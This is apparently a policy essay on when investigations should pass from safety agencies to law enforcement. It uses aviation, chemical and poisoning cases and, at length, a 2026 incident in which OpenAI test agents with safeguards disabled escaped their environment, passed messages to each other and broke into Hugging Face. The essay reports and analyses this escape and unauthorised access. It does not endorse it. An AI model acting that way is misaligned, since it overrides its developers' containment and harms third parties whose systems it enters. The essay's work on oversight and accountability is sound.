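The objection had some merit. Simeone (1999) reported in *Egypt Air 990* that a crew member had said "I have made my decision" and put his fate in God's hands. The transcript the Board later published contains no statement about a decision. In it, the relief first officer repeatedly says "I rely on God", a phrase many Muslims use in everyday life. On November 19 Hall condemned the leaks and speculation, but he also said that the crash "might be the result of a deliberate act" (Los Angeles Times, *Official Suggests Flight 990 Downed by ‘Deliberate Act’*).

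The FBI investigated anyway. Two of its agents and a psychologist were among seven experts who reached Cairo that day to look into the backgrounds of the pilots and passengers. In December the NTSB thanked investigators from both agencies for their work.

In March 2002 the Board concluded that the relief first officer's movements of the controls had caused the crash, but it could not determine why he made them. Egypt's aviation authority rejected this and blamed a mechanical fault in the elevator, the part of the tail that raises and lowers the nose.

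Keeping the Board in the lead was probably the right decision. The only suspect had died in the crash, so he could not flee or strike again. If he had accomplices, agents could look for them without taking charge of the wreckage. The Board could test Egypt's mechanical theory, which, if correct, would have mattered to every airline flying a 767. An FBI takeover would also have strengthened Egypt's belief that the Americans had already made up their minds.

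The way the government reached that decision is more worrying. If the reports about Mubarak are right, it made the decision because a foreign leader asked. It might have done the same even if the evidence had pointed to a living accomplice.

### West, Texas: one site, two questions

On the evening of April 17, 2013, a fire broke out at a fertilizer business in the small town of West. About twenty minutes later, some 30 tons of ammonium nitrate detonated. Fifteen people died, most of them firefighters and other emergency responders, and more than 260 were injured.

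The ATF and the Texas State Fire Marshal's Office took charge of the site. The US Chemical Safety Board, a small federal agency modelled on the NTSB, also sent a team. Its statute requires it to coordinate with other agencies but, unlike the NTSB's, does not give its investigations priority, so the board had no legal leadership role to hand over.

The board's chairman, Rafael Moure-Eraso, complained to Senator Barbara Boxer that the ATF had largely kept his investigators off the site for weeks. By the time they could work there properly, he wrote, cranes and bulldozers used in the search for the fire's cause had irreversibly altered it. The ATF, which had been the agency with an unwelcome safety finding in the TWA case, controlled the evidence in West.

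In May 2013 the ATF and the fire marshal classified the cause as undetermined. They could not rule out the building's electrical wiring, a golf cart or arson. Three years later the ATF announced that someone had set the fire deliberately and offered a reward of up to $50,000. It said it had conducted more than 400 interviews and used laboratory tests to eliminate every plausible accidental cause. By the tenth anniversary of the explosion, nobody had been charged with setting the fire.

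Critics objected to the reasoning. NFPA 921, the guide that American fire investigators generally follow, warns against calling a fire arson just because investigators have ruled out the accidental causes they considered. They may have overlooked a cause, or the explosion may have destroyed the evidence of it. The ATF stood by its science but kept much of its evidence private because the criminal case was open, so outsiders cannot check whether it has good evidence of arson.

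People needed to know why the fertilizer exploded, whether an arsonist or a faulty wire started the fire. In January 2016 the Chemical Safety Board reported that the company had stored it in wooden bins inside a wooden building without sprinklers. The board counted 19 other Texas sites that kept large stocks of the same fertilizer within half a mile of a school, hospital or nursing home.

The board reached these conclusions despite the weeks it lost, but the delay kept it from studying the blast site before heavy machinery went through. The criminal investigators had a fair claim to examine the fire's origin first, but they did not need to control access to the whole site to do so.

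### Oregon: a crime that looked like an outbreak

In September and October 1984, 751 people in and around The Dalles, a small Oregon city, caught salmonella. At least 45 went to hospital, and all of them survived. Followers of the Indian guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh, who had built a commune nearby, had contaminated salad bars and other food at local restaurants. They were testing a plan to keep voters at home during the county election that November.

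County, state and federal health investigators traced the illness to salad bars at ten restaurants. They could not find a food, supplier or water source that all ten shared. State officials suggested that infected restaurant workers had spread the bacteria through poor hygiene.

Some residents suspected the commune from the start, and in February 1985 Congressman James Weaver accused it in a speech to the House. Investigators got their breakthrough that September, when Rajneesh himself accused his former secretary, Ma Anand Sheela, and several others who had just left the commune. Police and FBI agents searched the commune in October 1985 and found a culture in its laboratory that matched the outbreak strain. Sheela and another leader later pleaded guilty.

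In 1997 Thomas Török and other health investigators explained in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* why they had initially discounted a deliberate act. Nobody had claimed responsibility, and they saw no clear motive. Some restaurant workers had fallen ill before most of the customers, which suggested a source in the kitchens. The investigators knew of no earlier case of this kind, and outbreak investigations often fail to find a source.

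These were all sensible reasons to think an accident was more likely. Almost every salmonella outbreak is an accident, and the FBI would soon stop listening to a health department that called about all of them. But most of the reasons were about evidence the investigators didn't have, and health officials are poorly placed to look for a motive. The commune's bitter fight with the county was public knowledge, and a detective might have taken it more seriously than an epidemiologist did.

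The mistake left the group free for about a year. During that time its leaders plotted to murder the chief federal prosecutor in Oregon, and one of them tried to kill Rajneesh's doctor with an injection. An earlier criminal investigation might have interrupted these crimes. Prosecutors could still prove the poisoning because public health laboratories had kept samples of the outbreak strain, although nobody had warned the laboratories that a criminal case might need the samples.

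### Four kinds of transfer error

An early transfer puts criminal investigators in charge before the evidence points to a person. The West investigation is the closest example, although the ATF was there from the start and never formally took over from the Chemical Safety Board. The sign of an early transfer is that the agency controlling the evidence still lists ordinary accidents among its main explanations, as the ATF did with the wiring and the golf cart. Officials nearly made an early transfer in the EgyptAir investigation too, preparing a handover while translators were still arguing over the recording.

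When a transfer comes too late, a safety agency is left investigating a crime, as happened in Oregon. This error is the hardest to see at the time, because an investigation that has missed a crime looks much like one that has correctly found an accident. The best warning sign is an accident theory that doesn't explain the strangest fact, which in Oregon was that the outbreak involved ten restaurants with no common source. The sign is more worrying if nobody has asked the police to look at the same facts.

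In an informal transfer, leadership passes from one agency to another without a decision. TWA 800 is the clear example. Such a transfer is easy to recognize because safety investigators start asking permission for things the law already lets them do, such as photographing wreckage, and nobody can produce a document that explains why.

A transfer of leadership with no end point continues after the evidence stops supporting it. The sign is that investigators begin to justify continuing by what they have not yet searched instead of what they have found. The FBI's TWA inquiry had reached that point by early 1997, when agents were dredging the seabed with scallop trawlers although the specialists had agreed for months that the wreckage showed no sign of an attack. Informal transfers are especially likely to drag on because there is no original finding to review or withdraw.

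## What the law provided when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems. It had reported the break-in to law enforcement but did not know whose agent was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI said its own models had broken in during an internal test while trying to find the test's answers. The suspected attack had become a case of autonomous misbehaviour, and American law had no procedure for that change. No safety agency had a claim to the case, and no rule covered what law enforcement should do with it once it emerged that an AI had broken in without anyone directing it to.

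### Five days as an attack

OpenAI had been testing how well its models could hack, with some safeguards switched off, in an environment meant to keep them off the open internet. In its August technical report, OpenAI dates their escape to July 8 and the compromise of Hugging Face to July 11–13. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, gave Reuters the same dates for the compromise, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*. Hugging Face's own analysis dates the start of the hacking to July 9, according to the Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* (2026). These dates are compatible because the longer period includes time the agents spent elsewhere on the internet. They were inside Hugging Face for about two and a half days.

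Someone could also argue that the incident began in May. *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents hijacked Hugging Face user accounts that month and looked for weaknesses in the site. OpenAI says these agents were doing unrelated research and that it has no evidence of a connection to the July break-in. The start date would determine which logs an investigator should demand and how long the company had to notice.

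Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, said an autonomous agent system had run the whole intrusion. The company could not tell which model powered the agents, but it considered a commercial model that someone had tricked into ignoring its restrictions, or a freely downloadable model that had none. Under both explanations, a person had picked the target. That was a sensible assumption, since the intruder had taken credentials and moved from one internal system to another, as a human thief would. But Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, later wrote that the agent's sophistication had made the company suspect a leading AI lab, a suspicion the disclosure did not mention.

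OpenAI read the announcement and contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. OpenAI dates this contact to July 17. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates it to July 16, while Reuters reported that the companies did not communicate until about July 20. Reuters' sources may have meant the first conversation about OpenAI's role in the intrusion.

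The two companies found the connection partly by luck. On July 19 a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to odd activity on its own network, and staff traced it to the hacking test. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them after the break-in. It also told OpenAI that its investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server. Paganini (2026), in *Reuters*, gives a slightly earlier date, citing the news agency's sources, who said that OpenAI staff found the evidence in internal logs over the weekend of July 18 and 19. OpenAI complained of "several inaccuracies" in the Reuters report but did not list them.

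Hugging Face had a record of more than 17,000 actions by the intruder, and OpenAI had logs of what its agents were doing at the time. An investigator with access to both could have matched them before July 20, especially with an OpenAI server name to start from. It isn't clear when Hugging Face noticed that name or understood what it meant.

OpenAI had also missed earlier chances to recognise the problem. On June 27 its responders traced suspicious network activity to the same kind of hacking test, and on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On July 5 OpenAI found that an intruder had gained administrator control of an internal software store. It opened a security incident, took the store offline, blocked the routes the agents had used and told the vendor about the flaw. Hacking tests resumed on July 7, and by the next day agents had found another way out.

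The July 5 response would have been reasonable if the problem had been a software vulnerability. The incident response leaders did not yet understand that the agents had been leaving one another messages and sharing techniques, so they closed one route and left the agents free to look for others. Health officials in Oregon made a similar mistake, although the hidden cause in that case was a human plot rather than a model's behaviour.

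### A cause that both companies accepted

In its statement of July 21, OpenAI (2026) said that a combination of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable prototype, had carried out the break-in. It said the models were "hyperfocused" on solving the test and went to extreme lengths to do so. Delangue said the same day that Hugging Face strongly believed OpenAI had "no malicious intent".

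The agent was probably hunting for test answers. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee, who said the agent ran every destructive cloud command in a mode that only simulates the result. That fits a model looking for answers better than a saboteur, though a careful thief might do the same.

But the cause was first settled by OpenAI, which had lost control of the models, and Hugging Face, the victim, which was by then working closely with OpenAI. By July 21 OpenAI had accepted Hugging Face into a program that gave it wider access to OpenAI's models for security work. Delangue's opinion may still be sincere, but because of this relationship a police force should not close a case based on it.

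OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to check its findings, and asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to study how the models had behaved. Their 91-page analysis appeared on August 26, the same day as OpenAI's report. OpenAI had asked them to look only at July 7 to July 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Those dates leave out the warnings in June, the July 5 discovery and OpenAI's response after July 19. A safety board would want to examine all of these events, because it needs to know why people missed the problem as well as what the models did.

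OpenAI acknowledged in its report on the case that the behaviour of agents does not always fit neatly into the usual safety or security categories. It is now drafting a procedure that will specify which behaviours staff must escalate, which teams must take part, and who may pause a test or isolate a system. OpenAI found that it needed a handoff rule even though its staff all work for one company and can look at the same logs.

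### What became of the police report

Hugging Face said only that it had reported the incident to "law enforcement agencies". Reuters reported that the FBI was among them and had heard about the break-in before Hugging Face learned of OpenAI's role from OpenAI. The FBI declined to comment to Fox Business. Combs (2026), in *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*, got the same response on July 23. A week after OpenAI's statement, Forlini still listed as unanswered whether and when Hugging Face had told the FBI.

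On July 21 it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Even if it had, federal prosecutors could have pursued a case without its support, though they would still have had to decide whether anyone had committed a crime. No agency appears to have said publicly that it opened a case, closed one, or took the lead.

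Paganini takes the FBI's involvement as a sign that someone thought the incident deserved more than an internal review, but the evidence for this is weak. Hugging Face went to the police when it believed an outsider had attacked it, so its police report shows what the company suspected on July 16 and doesn't show what the FBI thought after July 21.

The FBI often refuses to confirm or deny an investigation, so as not to warn a suspect. But it announced that it was closing its TWA 800 inquiry, so the safety investigators and the families knew the inquiry was over. If the FBI instead dropped the Hugging Face case on July 22 without announcing it, an engineer at OpenAI would have no way of knowing that a prosecutor no longer wanted the evidence.

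State officials acted more openly. In early August, fifteen state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve all its records of the breach, including notes an agent had left itself about escaping its controls (Stan, 2026, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*). This is the closest thing to a preservation notice in the public record, and it came about two weeks after OpenAI identified its models as the source.

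By then both companies had rebuilt compromised machines. Hugging Face had disclosed its rebuilding on July 16. OpenAI had wiped and reinstalled the servers it knew the agents had compromised, deleted administrator accounts they had created, and started rebuilding a whole cluster. These were sensible ways to contain the damage. OpenAI says it preserved the storage of the compromised software store on July 5 and used a controlled process to save the agents' files on the outside service. The loss of evidence may therefore have been small, but the companies seem to have decided for themselves what to keep.

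Alabama announced a subpoena on August 24, according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). The state accused OpenAI of a "complete lack of oversight and adequate safeguards". An OpenAI spokesperson said the company would share its technical report with relevant government authorities, according to the Deccan Chronicle's *US State Launches Probe into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach*. The technical report's account of the response names CrowdStrike, METR, Redwood, Hugging Face and the software vendor JFrog, but no government agency.

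In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry through the Senate subcommittee on disaster management, which he chairs. Kapko (2026), in *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*, reported that Hawley wanted internal communications and technical details by October 1. He complained that the outside reviewers had seen too little of what led up to and followed the break-in.

None of these inquiries had investigative priority over the others. Alabama was looking for violations of law, and Hawley was also asking who is liable when an AI system goes rogue. Either might uncover the technical cause. But a company facing a subpoena will have its lawyers review every answer, so OpenAI's engineers had less reason to speak freely than an airline mechanic talking to the NTSB.

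### The federal directive on cyber incidents

The closest thing to a federal rule for this case was the 2016 cyber directive (Presidential Policy Directive 41). Under it, the FBI pursues the attacker. The victim now gets help from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which Congress created within the Department of Homeland Security in 2018. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence supports both agencies with intelligence.

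The directive's one advantage over the NTSB statute is that nobody has to guess the cause of an incident before deciding whether the directive applies. It defines a cyber incident as an event on a network that endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of computers or data, whether or not there is an attacker. The Hugging Face break-in met this definition on July 16, when everyone suspected an outsider, and still met it on July 21.

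The FBI could trace the break-in to AI agents in an OpenAI test and end its investigation there. CISA could help Hugging Face fix the vulnerabilities and warn other companies about them. Neither agency's job includes finding out why a model broke out of its test, or whether another lab's models would do the same. In aviation, the NTSB would investigate questions like these.

OpenAI also falls on both sides of the division between CISA's role and the FBI's. Its agents took over parts of its own network, so it was a victim and could have asked CISA for help. But the FBI would have needed to search the same servers for the source of the attack on Hugging Face before CISA helped rebuild them.

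The directive names lead agencies only for a "significant" cyber incident, one likely to cause demonstrable harm to national security, foreign relations, the economy, public confidence, civil liberties, health or safety. For such an incident, agencies form a Cyber Unified Coordination Group to run the response. In smaller cases, the FBI and CISA do the same kinds of work without a formal lead.

An official could reasonably have classed the Hugging Face break-in as significant or not significant. The agents reached a limited amount of internal data and some private code, and Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and datasets. But much of the AI industry downloads and depends on those models and datasets, and agents with administrator access might have altered them. No decision either way is public. If officials decided that the incident was not significant, that would explain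 why nobody named a lead agency.

The directive also tells federal responders to protect details of an incident and generally to let the victim decide what to tell the public. That approach suits this case less well than it suits the theft of a bank's customer records, because the companies that most needed to know the cause were OpenAI's competitors, who were running similar tests.

The directive appears to remain in force, since a presidential directive normally stands until a president changes it and the Trump administration's planned review has not led to a public replacement. The National Cyber Incident Response Plan, which turns the directive into procedures, also dates from 2016. CISA published a draft update for comment in December 2024 but does not appear to have issued a final version. The draft keeps the same division between pursuing attackers and helping victims, so finishing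 it would not have created a safety inquiry.

### Laws that require notice

Several governments have passed laws that require AI developers to report serious incidents. These laws determine which agency hears about an incident first, and that can decide which agency leads the response by default.

| Law | Recipient | Deadline | Role of police or security agencies | In force in July 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
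| California's SB 53 | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The 24-hour warning goes to an appropriate authority, which may be the police | Yes |
| New York's RAISE Act | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | No procedure for transferring an investigation | No, it takes effect in January 2027 |
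| Article 73 of the EU AI Act | The market surveillance authority where the incident occurred | 15 days; 10 days for a death; 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | No procedure for transferring an investigation | No |

Of the three laws, only California's was in force, and it is doubtful that it required a report. It covers a loss of control over a model only when someone dies or suffers bodily injury, which did not happen here. It also covers a model that uses deception to get around its developer's controls, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. OpenAI's lawyers could argue that the models were in a hacking test and did what it was designed to provoke. A regulator could reply that the test was meant to provoke hacking against practice targets, not an escape from the test.

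SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. The risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage, so the Hugging Face break-in was far too small to qualify. The legislature also used this definition only to decide what developers must plan for and report, not who investigates.

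SB 53 allows California officials to pass incident reports to the federal government or to other state agencies, but it does not require them to and sets no standard of proof for deciding when to do it. An emergency services official who read a report and suspected sabotage could call the FBI, but SB 53 does not specify who should hold the evidence afterwards.

Article 73 contains the most useful provision for an investigator. A company must carry out its own investigation of the incident, but until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the AI system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the cause. This partly serves the purpose of a preservation notice without anyone having to suspect a crime, and it could help the police as much as a safety agency. However, the duty covers the AI system and may not extend to the servers of a company that the system broke into.

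The article would not have applied to OpenAI's prototype in any case. It covers "high-risk" systems that companies sell or put into use in the EU, such as software for hiring or medical devices. Article 55 of the Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. It is debatable whether this duty covers a prototype that its developer never released.

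Faster deadlines would have made little difference in July. OpenAI identified its models as the source on July 20 and told the public on July 21, before a 72-hour deadline would have expired on July 23 or California's 15-day deadline on August 4. The delay came earlier, before OpenAI knew it had anything to report. Notice of the July 5 compromise might have helped, but none of these laws clearly covers a model that takes over its own developer's software and harms nobody.

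So the victim made the first report to any authority, by calling the police. Other victims will probably do the same, because a company with an intruder on its network has no reason to think of an AI safety office. An AI incident may often start with the FBI, whereas an aviation incident starts with the safety agency, and someone then has to notice that the AI incident belongs elsewhere.

### The bills in Congress

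Congress has many proposals for the missing institutions. Senator Markey's bill and the bipartisan review board bill of November 2026 come closest to a safety board. According to DiMolfetta, the November proposals also include safeguards for the federal government's own AI agents and closer coordination between CISA and technology providers. It is not clear how the review board would work alongside an open criminal case, or whether it would have to step aside for one.

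The United States had a similar body, the Cyber Safety Review Board, until the Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members in January 2025. President Biden created the board by executive order in 2021, and it brought together officials and industry experts to study major intrusions. The department could convene it after agencies had formed a coordination group under the 2016 directive, so the review normally followed the emergency response. A board that works this way rarely needs a handoff rule, because it does not compete with the FBI for fresh evidence. But it also learns the cause late, and after the Hugging Face break-in, other labs needed to know the cause within days.

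The other bills are mostly about reporting and control. Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June before the break-in, would give developers seven days to report dangerous activity to the Commerce Department, which would pass the most serious cases to congressional leaders within 48 hours, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). The published summary does not mention the FBI.

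Two days after OpenAI's statement, Moran and Representative Ted Lieu proposed the AI Kill Switch Act. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow down or shut down a dangerous model, in consultation with the Commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), from Lieu's office. *OpenAI cyber incident fuels Capitol Hill action*, also from Lieu's office, lists triggers that include at least 10 deaths, at least $100 million in economic damage, and a model's attempt to evade shutdown. The bill gives the department a power to contain models, but shutting down and wiping a model could destroy evidence that a prosecutor needs, and the Attorney General is not among the officials the department would have to consult.

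Two Senate texts from July deal with incidents more broadly. The Secure AI Development Act, introduced on the same day as OpenAI's statement, aims to improve how the government tracks security and safety incidents, according to AIP's *Secure AI Development Act of 2026* (2026). A bill text from Senator Warner's office (2026) would create an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board and provide for testing powerful models before their public release, but the prototype that did most of the breaking in was never intended for release. The text also lists hostile techniques such as data poisoning, model theft and attacks meant to weaken a model's safety controls. Every technique listed is something done to an AI system, whereas OpenAI's agents carried out this break-in themselves.

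In November Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy outlined a SAFE AI Act. CyberScoop's *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (2026) reported that it would require developers to publish and follow safety frameworks, and that it would impose civil penalties and set up channels for working with the government and outside researchers. The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reported that a bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would require large developers to undergo independent audits. An auditor checks whether a company follows its own rules, which is useful before an accident but does not put anyone in charge afterwards.

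An earlier draft from Obernolte and Trahan could remove some of the existing duties. It would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). If the final wording covered incident reporting, California's emergency office might stop receiving incident reports before any federal office was ready to take them.

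The public summaries of these bills do not mention a clause on what happens when a reported incident may be a crime. The omission is understandable, because the sponsors are trying to get companies to report to the government at all, and a clause on criminal cases would bring in the judiciary committees and the Justice Department. But Congress left the same gap in transport law until after TWA 800.

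Some members of Congress doubt that new law is needed. At a House Oversight Committee hearing on December 2, Representative Eric Burlison pointed to existing statutes on computer crime, fraud and theft, and warned that a rule that takes two or three years to write may be outdated by the time it takes effect. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit, argued to the committee that such incidents stem from human decisions about how to build and supervise a test, so the law could hold operators to a standard of reasonable care.

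Chilson is right that people made the decisions that mattered, and a court could apply his standard without any new agency. But courts work slowly and judge one defendant at a time. The main federal hacking law also requires intent, as CyberScoop notes, so it is uncertain whether anyone committed a crime. Chilson's argument is more useful for deciding who should pay than for deciding who should examine the logs in the first week.

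### Who takes charge after notice

Before the break-in, researchers had already considered what should happen in the hours after a warning. In their 2025 RAND study, Somani and colleagues divide the response to a loss of control into detecting the problem, escalating it to people who can act, and containing it. They want companies and governments to agree on the escalation steps beforehand and practise them. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, focused on models that companies use only internally. Its report *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) recommended that developers and governments prepare emergency plans together.

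RAND's approach depends on someone recognising a loss of control and raising the alarm. OpenAI's responders had the evidence on June 27 and July 5 but did not recognise it as a loss of control, so an escalation procedure would have helped only if its triggers were specific enough to require escalation regardless of their judgement. Apollo's starting point fits this case better, because the model mainly responsible was an internal prototype that outsiders did not know about. With a joint plan, the government would at least have known whom to call at OpenAI. But the plan would also have given OpenAI a role in the response when its conduct most needed investigating. That is tolerable while everyone is trying to stop a model, but much less so once the inquiry begins.

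Both proposals are mainly about regaining control, and neither settles which agency should investigate when the first report describes an attack and the evidence later points to a runaway model. But a modest version of either could have shortened the July incident. When Hugging Face went to the police, OpenAI's hacking tests were still running, and on July 19 agents were still taking over more of OpenAI's own servers. Hugging Face suspected one of the handful of leading labs. If someone had been responsible for calling each lab on July 16 and asking it to check its logs, OpenAI might have stopped the tests three days sooner.

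## Which facts should trigger a transfer in an AI incident

If Congress copied the transport rule for AI, the lead would pass to the FBI when the circumstances reasonably indicated an "intentional criminal act". If nobody directed the AI agent, it is unclear whose intention would count. Lawyers have argued about this since July 2026, and officials can't wait for them to agree before deciding who examines the logs. A better trigger is evidence that a hostile human directed the AI system or tampered with it. Investigators can often find such evidence in account records and instructions, without first deciding whether anyone broke the law.

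### What the hacking law requires

Under the main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a prosecutor must prove what the defendant knew or intended, as well as what happened. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), a law firm's note to clients, sets out how this mental element varies between offences.

- For entering a computer without authorization and obtaining information, the defendant must have entered intentionally.
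- For entering a computer to commit fraud, the defendant must have intended to defraud.
- For sending harmful code, the defendant must have sent it knowingly and intended the damage.
- For causing damage recklessly after breaking in, the defendant need not have intended the damage, but must have entered intentionally.

Each offence requires a person who meant to do something to someone else's computer. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?*, notes that hacking law assumes a human intended the break-in. Under Justice Department policy, prosecutors must also be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorized. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, a CyberScoop article of October 2, applied this to the break-in at Hugging Face and found lawyers divided. Nobody at OpenAI knew that its agents were inside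 Hugging Face until about a week after the agents had left.

Leonard Bailey, who once headed the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer crime section, told CyberScoop he would not consider a charge under the current Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. He also doubted that an amendment would help, since such laws are supposed to be neutral about technology.

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate hearing that if you replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the published accounts of the case, they would read like an indictment with a confession attached. The comparison shows how serious the conduct was, but it also adds the missing element of intent. An employee has his own intentions, and American courts can hold a company criminally liable for what he does on the job if he does it at least partly for the company's benefit. Cohen and colleagues note that no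 court has yet decided how to measure intent when an AI system caused the intrusion.

Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, thinks that only the first company could say it did not know its agents might do this. He argues that after a second, third or fourth incident, the conduct is at least knowing. But a company that has read about OpenAI's agents knows only of a risk that its own might escape, while the CFAA's offences concern a particular intrusion. Kajunju's argument works better for recklessness, which means consciously disregarding a risk.

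Repetition would also be an awkward trigger. The count could only start once incidents became public, since an Anthropic model broke into outside systems in January 2026 and the company did not find out until August. If the count started with OpenAI's announcement on July 21, one of the first organisations that could not claim ignorance would be the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, because its test agents targeted real people between July 25 and 28. Incidents with identical logs would therefore go to different agencies depending on what other organisations had announced that month.

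An appeals court has considered a milder case about an AI shopping assistant that Amazon wanted to keep off its site. Judge Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, wrote that the CFAA "contemplates access by a person" and that the assistant was a tool. The court thought that the customer who sent the assistant had accessed Amazon's computers, and that the company that made it probably had not. That reasoning is hard to apply to Hugging Face, because there was no customer. The court also left open whether a company could control an agent in a way that would count as access by the company itself.

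### Recklessness and the company as defendant

Cohen and colleagues think a prosecutor could try charging the recklessness offence. A company that switches off safeguards, tells a capable model to exploit software flaws, and leaves it a route to the internet may be disregarding a known danger. *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026) reports that Michael Zweiback, a former federal cybercrime prosecutor, also thinks the Justice Department has statutes it could use against a company that tests its agents recklessly.

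The essay *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* points out that liability still requires someone to have entered the computer intentionally, and concludes that no defendant had that intent. It argues that attributing the intent to the model would not help, because that comes close to granting it personhood.

Cohen and colleagues cite Robert Morris's conviction to argue for liability. In 1988 Morris released a program that copied itself across the early internet and did more damage than he expected, and an appeals court upheld his conviction three years later. His case differs from OpenAI's because he intended his program to enter other people's computers, while OpenAI intended its models to stay inside the test.

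A corporation can be a defendant under the CFAA, but its intent is hard to establish. Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, told Tucker it would be "pretty hard" to attribute an agent's purpose to the company that built it. If a manager had seen the agents break into Hugging Face and let them continue, a prosecutor would have a much better case.

Civil law gives victims more options. They could sue for negligence but would have to show that a company failed to take precautions against foreseeable harm, according to the Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*. A California law in force since January 2026 also bars defendants from arguing that their AI caused the harm autonomously. A legal nonprofit has relied on this law in a suit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). OpenAI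 calls the suit "completely without merit". The nonprofit must still show that OpenAI acted "knowingly", as California's hacking statute requires.

Mills (2026) reports in *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* that prosecutors had charged nobody by mid-October, and that Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy had introduced a bill to extend the CFAA to the operators of AI agents. The bill may be a good way to hold companies responsible. But if a handoff rule depended on evidence of a crime, the bill could also give the FBI the lead in many cases of autonomous misbehaviour, even though these cases most need a safety investigation. Congress could make this change without debating which agency should lead.

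### Three triggers compared

A trigger based on evidence of a crime covers thieves, spies and saboteurs who use AI, because their conduct is plainly illegal. It may also cover a company whose carelessness turns out to be an offence. It covers much autonomous misbehaviour if Ohm is right about the CFAA but none if Bailey is, and an official at the scene could not tell which of them is right.

Companies could use paperwork to avoid this trigger. Cohen and colleagues sensibly advise them to record a risk assessment before any test with reduced safeguards, because the record can help defeat a charge of recklessness, but the same record could keep the FBI from taking the lead. Prosecutors also have discretion. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) quotes TechCrunch's suggestion that the Justice Department might be keener to bring charges if the agents had come from a Chinese company.

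A trigger based on severity would transfer leadership once deaths or losses passed a threshold, whatever the cause. Its big advantage is that nobody has to guess the cause. It would catch both a state's attack on a power grid and a runaway agent that did the same damage. But it would also put police in charge after a faulty update shut down a hospital's computers, when the urgent task is to find other hospitals that run the same software. It would miss serious attempts that failed and most espionage, because a spy can copy files without breaking anything.

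A numerical threshold is easy to manipulate, since the company involved usually produces the first damage estimate. It could describe one large incident as several small ones, or leave out losses it has not finished counting. A victim who wants the FBI's help is tempted to overstate the losses.

The third candidate is evidence of a hostile human, meaning a person who intended harm and caused the incident by directing the AI system or tampering with it. This covers outside hackers, spies, and employees who sabotage their own company's model. It deliberately excludes runaway agents and careless companies. Police take the lead to catch a culprit, and there may not be one when an agent runs away.

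FBI Director Kash Patel seems to see his agency's job similarly. He told Congress in September that, with limited resources, the bureau should pursue people who create rogue models "with the intention to commit a criminal act". In June, the president had already ordered the Attorney General to prioritize cases against anyone who "utilizes AI" to break into computers (Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026)). That wording also fits someone acting deliberately better than a company whose test went wrong.

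This trigger's most serious weakness is that it misses attacks whose author left no trace. Someone might have planted a hidden behaviour in a model's training data a year earlier, and the result would look like autonomous misbehaviour. An attacker could also deliberately avoid the trigger by giving an agent a vague goal and letting it choose the victims, so that no log contains an order to attack anyone in particular. Conversely, a developer could cause an unwarranted transfer by blaming an unknown intruder for what its own model did.

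A safety inquiry has a fair chance of finding planted behaviour because it has to examine the model anyway, and a security agency can take over if it does. More laboratory work can't fix the main weakness of a trigger based on crime, which is that the meaning of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is unsettled.

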